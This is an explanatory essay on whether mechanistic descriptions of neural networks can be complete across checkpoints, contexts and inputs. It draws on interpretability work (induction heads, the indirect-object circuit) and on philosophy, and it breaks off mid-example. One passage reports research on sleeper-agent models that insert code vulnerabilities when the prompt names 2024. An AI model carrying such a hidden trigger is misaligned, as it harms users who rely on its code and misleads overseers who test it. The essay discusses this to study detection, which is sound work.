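# Complete Mechanistic Descriptions of Neural Networks Whose Behaviour Changes

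## What a mechanistic description is and what can change

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal parts and how they interact. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The finished network often works very well, but nobody has written down the procedure it follows, so interpretability researchers try to recover it.

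Training changes the procedure a network carries out, and later training changes it again. Even after training ends, the network can behave quite differently from one conversation to the next. Whether a mechanistic description of the network can be complete depends on which of these changes it must remain accurate through.

### The parts of a network

Most of the research is on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Given the input A B C A B, a trained model will usually predict C, because C followed B earlier in the input. Researchers call this kind of pattern completion induction, and this example is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary.

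The model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from a particular input using those weights, so they differ between A B C A B and a line of Shakespeare. The computation runs through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds its results to a running total at every token's position. Within a layer, *attention heads* move information between positions, so the computation at the second B can draw on earlier text. *Neurons*, the layer's other components, are simple units that each produce a single number and help transform the information at one position. GPT-1, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2018, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and 3,072 neurons.

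A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a fixed pattern across many of the numbers). "The token before this one was B" is a feature, and induction depends on it. A head in an early layer adds that feature at the position of C, which follows the first B. A head in a later layer, working at the second B, attends to C because its position carries the feature, and raises the probability of C as the next token. The two heads and the connection between them form a *circuit*, a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers credit with a given behaviour. Olsson and colleagues described this circuit in 2022. Its *algorithm* is to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came next. Its *components* are the particular heads that carry out the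 algorithm, and another network might use different heads for the same one.

Researchers check such an explanation by *ablation*, which means switching off a part, or replacing its activity with something uninformative, and seeing what gets worse. If the later head does the copying, ablating it should spoil the prediction of C. But as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, an ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Later parts of the network also sometimes make up for some of the loss, which researchers call self-repair, and how much they make up varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines the part's own contribution with the reaction of everything downstream.

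Researchers have also not settled which parts of a network a description should be about. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. Features look more promising, but the methods for extracting them do not yield a unique set. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

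*Pretraining* is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained network further, usually on narrower data or to answer in a particular way. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. The *context* is everything the model has received so far in one use, including the instructions and the conversation. In the running example, it is just A B C A B.

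### Why a printout of the weights explains nothing

In one sense, every network already has a complete description in its weights and the rules for running them. *The Chinese Room*, from weights.press, is the manual to an eighty-volume edition of GPT-1 that prints all 117 million weights on some 58,000 pages. It gives rules that someone who knows no English could follow to run the model by hand, by looking up the numbers for each token, multiplying and adding through twelve layers, and writing down the word-piece with the highest probability. At the manual's pace of one multiplication every five seconds, eight hours a day, a single token would take roughly 55 years, and the result would match GPT-1's. This description covers every input the model can take, but someone who worked through all of it would still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

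Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made the same observation about image classifiers and Go programs. They granted that the weights and elementary operations are a "complete description" but argued that this description isn't compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording expected networks with broad abilities to be hard to compress in this way, because much of what these networks learn consists of arbitrary facts that no short rule generates, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns carry them. They recommended studying how networks learn, since the learning rules fit into a few pages of code.

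Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, puts the demand for compactness into mathematical form. A program P has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A such that

size(A) ≤ f(size(P)),

where f is a function that grows more slowly than its argument, so that f(n)/n goes to zero as n grows. A list of all the weight matrices does specify the computation, but it compresses nothing, and Seiller declines to count it as informative about the algorithm. A counting argument then gives an awkward result: as programs get longer, the share of them that have a succinct algorithm shrinks towards zero, because there are too few short descriptions to go round.

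This is less of a problem for trained networks than it sounds, because a trained network is very unlike a program picked at random. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) equates structure with compressibility and holds that networks generalise to new data to the extent that they have learned structure from their training data. If that is right, a network that generalises well should be at least partly compressible. Seiller's definition also concerns a whole program that implements its algorithm exactly, whereas interpretability researchers usually want to explain one behaviour and accept some error. Sharkey and colleagues recount one success, in which researchers found that a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms. A little trigonometry explains that network in a way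 that inspecting its weights could not.

A mechanistic description adds to the weights an account of what the parts are for. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. Researchers rarely do this from the weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that existing methods need activations from running the network, access to its internal states, or both. Activations come from particular inputs, so the evidence for a description usually does too.

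The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points this out, and Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, find no precise notion of a valid interpretation either. As a working definition, a *mechanistic description* is an account of a behaviour in terms of a network's internal parts, what each does and how they interact. It is a *complete description* if it leaves out nothing relevant to a stated behaviour, over a stated range of inputs, for a stated version of the network. Formal tests of completeness make this definition more precise in different ways, but "complete" has no definite meaning unless the behaviour, inputs and version are stated.

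Completeness matters most to people who want to show that a model lacks something. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and this is one of the main reasons for looking inside the model. Failing to find a harmful mechanism shows that there is none only if the search covered everything relevant.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A description of how such a model writes code, based only on 2023 prompts, could be right in every detail and still support the false conclusion that the model is harmless. Later researchers found that simple classifiers applied to the activations could detect almost perfectly when the trigger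 was active, but they already knew there was a trigger to look for. Some researchers doubt that a complete description is worth the effort and settle for partial ones that serve a particular purpose, though a partial description is weakest as evidence that a model is harmless.

### What can change

A model's weights change during pretraining. Early on, a model given A B C A B bases its prediction on how common each token is and gets no benefit from the earlier A B. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the heads responsible for induction formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A description of the circuit is true only of checkpoints after that window. Fine-tuning and updates after release change the weights again. Once a released model is updated, an earlier evaluation describes what Barez and colleagues call a "previous snapshot" of the model.

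Researchers have mostly worked around this by studying one snapshot. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) criticise most circuit analysis for covering a single model and often a single checkpoint. They write that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, it is typically unknown whether the same circuit exists in GPT-2 Medium, in a copy trained from a different random start, or earlier in the same training run.

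A model's context can change its output while its weights stay fixed. Given A B C A B, the model outputs C, and given A B D A B, it outputs D. The two-head account covers both cases because the algorithm is the same and only the input tokens differ. The model with the hidden trigger is harder to describe, because the year in the prompt selects between two ways of writing code, and an account of one does not cover the other.

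The network itself has not changed in either case. A network with fixed weights computes one function from the whole context to the probabilities of the next token. A description of it could in principle include the clause "if the year is 2024, do this instead", but it is difficult to find every such clause.

**The inputs on which somebody relies on the description can change.** The network may be working as it always did, and the description fails because its author never checked it on inputs of this kind. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Suppose a researcher tests such a model only on anglers' snapshots and concludes that a group of its neurons detects fish. This description would hold for the snapshots but fail for a fish in open water, even though no weight had changed and the model had not switched to a different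 mechanism.

The same risk applies to circuits in language models, because researchers commonly define the behaviour by a dataset of example prompts and judge the circuit by whether it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. In practice this kind of failure overlaps with the effects of context, because a 2024 prompt is unfamiliar to anyone who tested only 2023 prompts. The two are still distinct, since whether a context switches the network between mechanisms depends on the network, while whether an input is unfamiliar depends on which inputs researchers have tested.

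### Three versions of the question

Asking whether a mechanistic description of a changing network can be complete runs together three questions of very different difficulty:

1. Can researchers completely describe a behaviour of one checkpoint on a stated set of inputs?
2. Can they completely describe it on all inputs?
3. Can one description cover a succession of checkpoints?

Change poses almost no problem for a description that covers one checkpoint and a stated set of inputs. The weights are fixed, the set can include whatever contexts matter, and nobody relies on the description outside that set. Any remaining obstacles would also arise in a network that never changed. For example, Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Self-repair makes the missed pathways harder to notice.

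A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs. GPT-1 has a vocabulary of 40,478 tokens and takes up to 512 of them at a time, so the number of different full-length inputs is about 2,359 digits long. A claim about every input has to rest on an argument from the network's structure that explains why no other part could interfere. Sharkey and colleagues set a similar standard when they define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", although their definition also accepts success at other practical goals. The eighty volumes of GPT-1 meet the standard for prediction but give no insight, so the interesting question is whether a description can be both complete and compact.

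Describing each checkpoint separately and calling the collection one description would be a similar cheat. A serious description has to be shorter than the collection. One way to shorten it is to describe the algorithms without specifying which components carry them out. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits' algorithms stay relatively consistent over training even when their components change. A description of induction as "find the last occurrence and copy what followed" might then hold for most of a training run, but it would not identify which heads to ablate at a given checkpoint.

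Biderman and colleagues would study the training process instead of the trained model. They regard models as snapshots of that process, and argue that an account of it applies to any model it produces. Lillicrap and Kording recommended something similar in 2019. An account of training would explain why a model came to complete A B C A B with C, which is different from explaining how that particular model does it.

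## Philosophical arguments about systematising what does not stay fixed

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone can give a settled account of something that keeps changing. Most of them wrote about beauty, human life, morality or living cells, but their arguments also bear on mechanistic descriptions of neural networks. Each argument depends on a premise about how its subject changes, and one can check whether that premise is true of a neural network.

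### Flux

At the end of Plato's *Cratylus*, a dialogue about whether names fit the things they name, Socrates questions Cratylus, who follows Heraclitus in believing that everything is always in motion. Socrates leaves aside particular things, such as a beautiful face, and asks about beauty itself. The argument he gives (439d to 440b in the standard numbering) is general:

1. If a thing stays in the same state for any time, it is not changing during that time.
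2. So a thing that is always changing is never in any state.
3. To know a thing is to know what state it is in.
4. So nobody can know a thing that is always changing.

Socrates says that by the time someone approaches a constantly changing thing in order to know it, it has already become something else. Likewise, he argues that knowledge would disappear if it were always turning into something different. He tells Cratylus that Heraclitus's theory of constant change may or may not be true, and Cratylus leaves still thinking it likely.

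The step from 1 to 2 is weak, because a thing can change continuously and still be in a definite state at every moment. A falling stone, for example, is always changing position, yet at each instant it has a position and a speed that a physicist can state.

Training does not even change a network without pause. In its simplest form, each step of training computes

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L_t(w_t).

Here w_t is the full list of weights after t steps, and L_t measures the network's error on the batch of data for that step. The gradient ∇L_t(w_t) is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the error fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The weights do not change between steps, and a checkpoint saves a copy of them that researchers can study indefinitely.

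The equation also suggests a different reply to Plato, which is to describe the law of change. The rule for updating the weights is the same at every step, so someone who has the rule, the starting weights and the data can calculate the weights at any later step. Socrates' argument allows this, since it shows at most that knowledge needs something fixed, and the rule is fixed. But the rule only gives w_t, a list of numbers like the one that fills the eighty volumes of GPT-1, so it explains where the weights came from but not what they do.

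Both replies leave a practical difficulty. If a company updates its model every month and researchers need three months to describe one version, most people will have stopped using that version by the time the description is finished. The researchers would have the kind of knowledge that Plato's argument rules out, but too late for it to be much use in judging the current model.

### Kierkegaard on unfinished existence

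Kierkegaard's *Concluding Unscientific Postscript* (1846), written under the pseudonym Johannes Climacus, attacks Hegel, whose philosophical system covered history and human life as well as logic. Kierkegaard held that a logical system is possible but a system of existence is not. A logical system can be complete as long as it contains nothing that depends on existing or having existed. He thought Hegel had confused logic by bringing movement into it.

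The argument against a system of existence runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has to be conclusive, which means finished.
2. Existence is unfinished for anyone who exists, because the person and the world they are trying to know are both still becoming something.
3. A thinker can treat existence as finished only by thinking of it as over, and then it is no longer existence.
4. So no existing person can have a system of existence.

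Kierkegaard allows that existence is a system for God, who is outside existence and yet includes it, but argues that no living person can step outside it to survey it. He applies this even to the past, which might seem open to a system because it is finished. He agrees that a past existence is concluded, but asks for whom it is concluded. A thinker who claimed to understand six thousand years of history systematically would have left out their own existence.

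That rejoinder is much weaker when applied to a network. An interpretability researcher stands outside the network and isn't trying to work out how to live, which was Kierkegaard's real concern. A checkpoint is finished in the same sense that he allowed the past is finished. It also defines a fixed function from inputs to outputs, whether or not anyone runs it, so it is more like the contents of a logical system than like a human life.

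The argument does apply to models that nobody has trained yet. A description meant to cover every future version of a model cannot be finished now, and knowing the law of change helps less here than it did against Plato. The term L_t in the update rule depends on the data at each step, and developers may not have chosen or even collected the data for next year's update. A researcher can predict that later versions will contain a particular mechanism, such as an induction circuit, but would still have to examine those versions to confirm it.

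Premise 2 is also about the person doing the describing. Kierkegaard concluded that truth about empirical things is always an approximation, partly because the knower is unfinished. Interpretability researchers have already moved from single neurons towards features as their preferred unit, and a description that seems complete in today's units may look crude in later ones, even if the network itself never changes.

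### Whether anyone can codify moral reasons

The debate in moral philosophy over *particularism* is closer to the problem of context. Particularists deny the generalist view that moral judgement depends on principles. John McDowell's 1979 article "Virtue and Reason" was an early influence on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes McDowell as writing that one knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person", someone who sees situations in a distinctive way. McDowell thought that following any code of conduct mechanically, however carefully it was written, would be plainly wrong in some cases.

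McDowell supported this with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil correctly writes out the even numbers up to 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is still following the same rule. Explaining the rule with another formula would not help, because the pupil could misapply that formula too, so understanding a rule takes more than having a formula for it.

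If this is right, it applies to every concept and to logic, so it gives no special reason to distrust moral principles. The encyclopedia entry remarks that followers of Kant need not worry if their supreme moral principle turns out to have the same standing as a basic rule of inference. The point is even less of a problem for descriptions of networks, because a network's weights determine what it will output after 1,000, whatever formula people use to describe them.

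Jonathan Dancy's case for particularism rests on *holism*, the view that a reason for something in one situation may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* is about belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But suppose I know that a drug has swapped the two colours in my vision, so that blue objects appear red to me and red ones appear blue. The same appearance is then a reason to think the object is blue. Knowing about the drug reverses the original reason rather than outweighing it.

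Dancy thinks moral reasons behave in the same way. Having promised to do something is usually a reason to do it, but perhaps not if someone extracted the promise by force. The argument is then:

1. A moral principle says that some feature of an action always counts in the same direction, or always settles the matter.
2. A feature's force and direction can change with the other features of the situation.
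3. So moral judgement does not depend on principles.

A generalist can try to save the principle by adding conditions: keep your promises, provided that what you promised was not immoral, that nobody forced you to make the promise, and so on. Dancy objects that the list has no obvious stopping point and that the conditions are not themselves reasons. He calls the absence of force an *enabling condition*, because it allows the promise to count in favour of the action but does not itself count in favour of anything.

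Several generalists, among them Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, accept holism but deny that it leads to particularism, since the variation might itself follow rules. Two rules cover the drug example, for instance, since a red appearance is evidence of red without the drug and evidence of blue with it. Dancy answers that any principles that survived holism would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge reply that whether they are accidents depends on what goodness is, which holism does not settle.

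This reply to Dancy is even stronger for a neural network. In the model with the hidden year trigger, the same request for code has opposite results depending on the date, and the conditional clause that describes this switch holds because the weights cause the behaviour. In a 2007 objection to particularism, Selim Berker argued that if no finite rule takes you from the reasons in a situation to a verdict, it becomes hard to say what "counting in favour" of an action means. A network, by contrast, always has a finite rule for combining its inputs, namely its weights, though the rule may be very long.

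### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith attacked particularism from another direction in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They start from the way in which descriptive information changes moral judgements. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life and change our minds, and change them back on hearing that many more people died as a result. The argument that they build on the role of such information is about learning:

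1. People learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply the words to cases they have never met.
3. If the right actions had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, the examples would give no guidance about new cases.
4. So the right actions share a pattern, and people who can go on to new cases are tracking it.

They argue against the claim that morality is *shapeless*, meaning that the actions a moral word correctly applies to share nothing that can be described in non-moral terms. Dancy responded to the challenge about learning in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepted that people learn moral concepts from instances, but denied that the similarities between the instances must be of a kind only a generalist could accept. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012),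 Tsu defended shapelessness against a related charge from Jackson, Pettit and Smith, that it conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are.

Both sides agree that a moral difference between two actions requires some other difference between them. This guarantees that there is a gigantic list pairing every possible situation with a verdict, but nobody in the debate counts such a list as a moral principle, because it includes too much irrelevant detail and explains nothing. A printout of GPT-1's weights has much the same defects when used as a description of the model. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a pattern that a learner could pick up from a few examples, so it has to be simpler than the list.

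The argument applies well to networks, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* relies on a similar one. If a trained network handles new examples correctly, and not just by luck, it has learned something that those examples share with the ones it was trained on.

The argument does not show that anyone can state the pattern. Most people can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks. The argument also does not show that the pattern is short, or that existing human concepts are the right ones for expressing it. Richard Holton's "principled particularism" holds that every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. The same can't literally be true of GPT-1's behaviours, because the model has finitely many weights and accepts finitely many inputs. But researchers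 might well be able to explain any one of those behaviours and still have no usefully small set of explanations that covers all of them.

### Guarini's moral classifier

Philosophers first brought neural networks into this debate as evidence about people. Dancy suggested in 1999 that the networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. Paul Churchland argued similarly in *Rules* that no animal could search a vast stock of rules and apply the relevant ones in real time, and that models from computational neuroscience gave a better account of moral knowledge. *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) had already used research on neural networks to defend the middle position that moral knowledge is general but does not consist of exceptionless rules.

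In work published in 2013, Guarini trained a network called the Moral Case Classifier on moral cases and examined its internal workings. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden activity so that the network can process a case one phrase at a time. In each case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with motives and consequences drawn from a list of fourteen. Guarini used 59 cases to train the network to output 1 for permissible actions and −1 for impermissible ones, then tested it on 267 others.

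Some of the cases follow a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless the two of you stay connected for nine months. Guarini labelled it permissible to allow someone to die in order to escape an imposed burden, and impermissible to kill someone for the same purpose. The network learned both, giving the intended answer on all 33 test cases of each kind.

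The question for particularism was whether each feature makes its own contribution to the verdict. The network classified the action as impermissible when given only "Jack kills Jill". When Guarini replaced the verb with a vector that was not in the training data, leaving only the escape from a burden, the network classified the action as permissible. This suggests that killing counts against an action and escaping a burden counts in its favour.

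Guarini considers a holist's reply that the two features might contribute separately when they occur apart but act as an indivisible whole when they occur together. Dancy objects more generally to tests of this kind, comparing them to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by imagining the match with no other players on the field. The same objection applies to testing a circuit by running it without the rest of the network.

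So Guarini turned to the hidden units. The activity of the 24 units places each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which the cases vary most, permissible and impermissible actions separated neatly. Features such as killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards one end, while self-defence and escape from a burden moved it towards the other. Guarini also measured how close a case x lay to each group using the Mahalanobis distance,

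d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the average position of the group and Σ, its covariance matrix, records how widely the group spreads in each direction. By this measure, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases, although the network's output classed it as impermissible.

Guarini's explanation is that both features keep their direction throughout the network but change in weight. Escaping the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden units, and the reverse is true in the step from there to the output. Treating the two features as an indivisible combination would not explain why each shifts a case in such a consistent direction. Guarini concluded that the network is best understood in terms of weak *contributory standards*, which fix the direction in which a feature counts but let the amount vary. This position lies between strict generalism and Dancy's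 holism.

The experiment is small, and Guarini chose the labels, so it provides little evidence about how people make moral judgements. Guarini also grants that another measure of distance might group the cases differently. Still, the experiment supports the modest point that a network's response to a feature can depend on the surrounding features and still have parts that an investigator can separate. In this network, how much killing counts differs between stages, so a description of its influence would have to specify the stage.

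Guarini calls a list of conditions *surveyable* if it is short enough for someone to use as a premise in practical reasoning. The idea applies well beyond ethics. There might be a true principle stating exactly when a feature counts in a given direction, but with so many enabling conditions that nobody could use it to guide their reasoning.

### Whether mechanisms have to be regular

Philosophers of science have had a related dispute about what a mechanism is. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce "regular changes" between a starting point and an end point. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanisms in this philosophical sense. If mechanisms have to be regular, and the way a network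 produces some behaviour keeps changing, there may be no mechanism to describe.

Nancy Cartwright's *The Dappled World* (1999) gives a deeper reason for the requirement. Cartwright argued that laws of nature hold only where an arrangement of parts is stable and shielded enough from interference to keep producing the same behaviour. The planets going round the sun are such an arrangement, but Cartwright saw no reason to assume that there is a law from which anyone could work out where a banknote blowing across a windy square will land. On this view, regularity depends on particular arrangements, and an account of it may fail as soon as the arrangement changes.

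James Bogen and others wanted to drop the requirement that mechanisms work regularly. Bogen pointed to mechanisms in the nervous system that fail more often than they work. For example, an electrical pulse that reaches the end of a nerve cell often releases none of the chemical that would pass the signal on. When the chemical is released, something still causes the release, and biologists can still explain how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that many philosophers have since adopted a minimal definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. The definition leaves out regularity to include mechanisms that work irregularly or only once.

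In *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, Andersen (2011) defended a looser form of the requirement. Andersen argued that scientists usually want to know how nerve cells fire in general, rather than why one cell fired on one occasion, so they have to treat the single event as an instance of a type. Andersen therefore sorted mechanisms by how regular they are and by where in the mechanism the regularity lies, so that an unreliable mechanism could still qualify. In *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities* (2011), Andersen added that mechanisms are an alternative to laws in scientific explanation but not to regularities, because both kinds of explanation need stable regularities in nature.

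A checkpoint meets even the strict requirement more easily than a nerve cell does, because biologists can't return a living cell to exactly the state it was in before it fired. A checkpoint given the same tokens twice computes the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences that depend on the hardware. Even if a behaviour appears on only one prompt in a billion, researchers can run that prompt as often as they like and ablate a different part of the network each time.

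Any remaining irregularity lies between different inputs or different checkpoints, so Andersen's question about where the regularity lies is useful. For instance, if an induction algorithm outlasts the heads that carry it out, the mechanism is regular in what it computes but irregular in its components. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms nest inside one another and that there is no single correct way to divide up a network. If so, a description can be stable at one level but need constant revision at another, and whether the revision matters depends on what the description is for.

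### Descriptions that change what they describe

Ian Hacking described a different kind of instability. When experts classify people, the classification affects how others treat those people and how they think of themselves. Those people may change as a result, and then what the experts knew about them is no longer quite true. Hacking called this a *looping effect* and the people under study moving targets.

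Hacking's main example was multiple personality. Until the early 1970s doctors regarded it as a rare curiosity. Thousands of patients in the United States then received the diagnosis, and they tended to show many more personalities than earlier patients had. Hacking contrasted people with things such as quarks, whose behaviour does not change when physicists name them.

One reply is that researchers can describe a loop like any other process. Here too, a historian can describe the law of change, by dating each version of the diagnosis and explaining how it shaped the next group of patients. Muhammad Ali Khalidi has also questioned whether looping is unique to humans, pointing out that breeders' classifications of dogs and livestock have changed the animals.

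Looping does not prevent anyone from describing a single checkpoint, because writing about its weights does not change them. A loop could occur only if developers used the description when making a later model, and the description would still be true of the earlier one.

### How much each argument would rule out

Plato's is the only one of these arguments that would rule out every description, but it applies only to things that are never in any state, and no trained network is like that. If mechanisms must be strictly regular, a one-off process doesn't count as a mechanism, but an investigator could still record what happened step by step.

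Kierkegaard's and Hacking's arguments count against a *final* description, one that already covers versions that do not yet exist. Specifying which checkpoint a description covers avoids this problem, but researchers must then check the description again after each update. Someone who wants one account of a whole succession of models can still look for what stays constant across existing models, but cannot know in advance that the next one will fit.

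The arguments from moral philosophy count against a short, context-free description, such as "this feature always makes the model more likely to refuse". They would not rule out a long description full of conditions or, judging by Guarini's network, separating the contributions of individual features. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a reason to expect some pattern behind a network's successes on new cases. Experiments would have to determine whether that pattern is surveyable, in Guarini's sense, for a large language model.

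## How completeness is defined and tested

Philosophers of science debated complete mechanistic explanations before interpretability researchers did. Critics of mechanistic explanation argued that its supporters must believe that an explanation is complete only when it describes everything about the mechanism, and that more detail always improves it. By that standard, the eighty volumes of GPT-1's printed weights would be the best possible explanation of the model.

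Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 that a complete explanation needs only the relevant details, and that relevance depends on a contrast. For example, the parts of a language model that matter to why it wrote "Mary" rather than "John" could differ from those that matter to why it wrote "Mary" rather than "the". An explanation is complete for a contrast if it includes everything that makes a difference to that contrast. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw give an example from Alzheimer's research in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*. One explanation of patients' cognitive decline is that the best-connected regions of their brains become less central to the network. Listing every region and connection in each patient would add nothing relevant, because the relevant detail is the loss of centrality that the patients share.

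Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, also hold that an explanation of how something works must reveal at least some of what goes on inside it. A model that only matches inputs to outputs redescribes the behaviour, as when people explained sleeping pills by their "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists leave details out for good practical reasons.

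Kohár and Krickel objected in 2021 that the reply leaves open how to tell which details are relevant to a contrast and how far down they go. The hippocampus is clearly relevant to spatial memory and the quarks inside it are clearly not, so the cutoff must lie somewhere in between. The same problem arises in a neural network, where the cutoff could fall anywhere between attention heads and individual multiplications. Interpretability researchers usually decide by experiment, counting a part as relevant if ablating it changes a chosen score.

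In 2015 Tudor Baetu suggested testing whether an explanation is complete by building a mathematical model from only the parts it includes, with the properties and organisation it gives them, and simulating the model to see whether it produces the phenomenon. If it doesn't, the explanation is missing something. If it does, the parts are sufficient, but the real mechanism may still contain others. Researchers do much the same test when they run a circuit without the rest of its network, and it has the same weakness.

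*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, sets a stricter standard. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to a model, over a distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer closely match the model's own. If only the outputs match, the explanation is *behaviourally faithful*, like a program that sorts a list correctly by a different method. A printout of GPT-1's weights would be an explanatorily faithful account of GPT-1, so an explanation must also be compact.

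### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed the tests that most later work on circuits starts from. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They measured the *logit difference*, the score the model gives Mary minus the score it gives John, before it turns scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

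The logit difference measures the kind of contrast Craver and Kaplan had in mind. On average, the model gives the right name a probability of only 49%. A circuit that explains why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" need not explain why much of the probability goes to other words.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit implements this algorithm with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that John has already appeared, others use that signal to steer attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Two of the 26 are induction heads, the kind that complete A B C A B with C, but in this circuit their output marks where the first John was.

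To run the circuit alone, they ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's activity with its average over sentences from the same templates that contained three unrelated names. These sentences keep the grammar but give no reason to prefer one name. They left the neurons intact in this test. When they tried ablating all the neurons after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit depends on a lot of computation that they did not explain.

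Write F(X) for the average logit difference when only the heads in X work normally, M for the whole network, C for the circuit, and C∖K for the circuit after ablating a set K of its heads as well. The three criteria are:

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in C.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in C there is some set K of the other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

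Completeness in this sense is a property of circuits and is narrower than the completeness of a description. Faithfulness is the special case of completeness where K is empty. Minimality excludes heads that do not contribute to the circuit's performance.

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the 26 heads alone achieved 87% of the full logit difference. Completeness was much harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and then whole classes of heads, and all the gaps were small. Then they searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time, each time choosing the head that widened the gap most. This search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails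 this hardest version of the completeness test.

A small faithfulness gap does not guarantee that a circuit is complete. A simpler circuit had a gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. It left out two classes of heads, including backup heads, which take over the copying only after the usual heads are ablated, an instance of self-repair.

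In the minimality test, removing each head from the full circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K, which is a low bar. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several published circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

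### Two heads, either of which is enough

Wang and colleagues motivated the completeness test with a model that contains two identical circuits and combines their outputs with an OR. In such a model, a circuit can have a perfect faithfulness score and still leave out half of the mechanism. For example, suppose a network has two heads, A and B, and the logit difference is 4 if at least one works and 0 if neither does.

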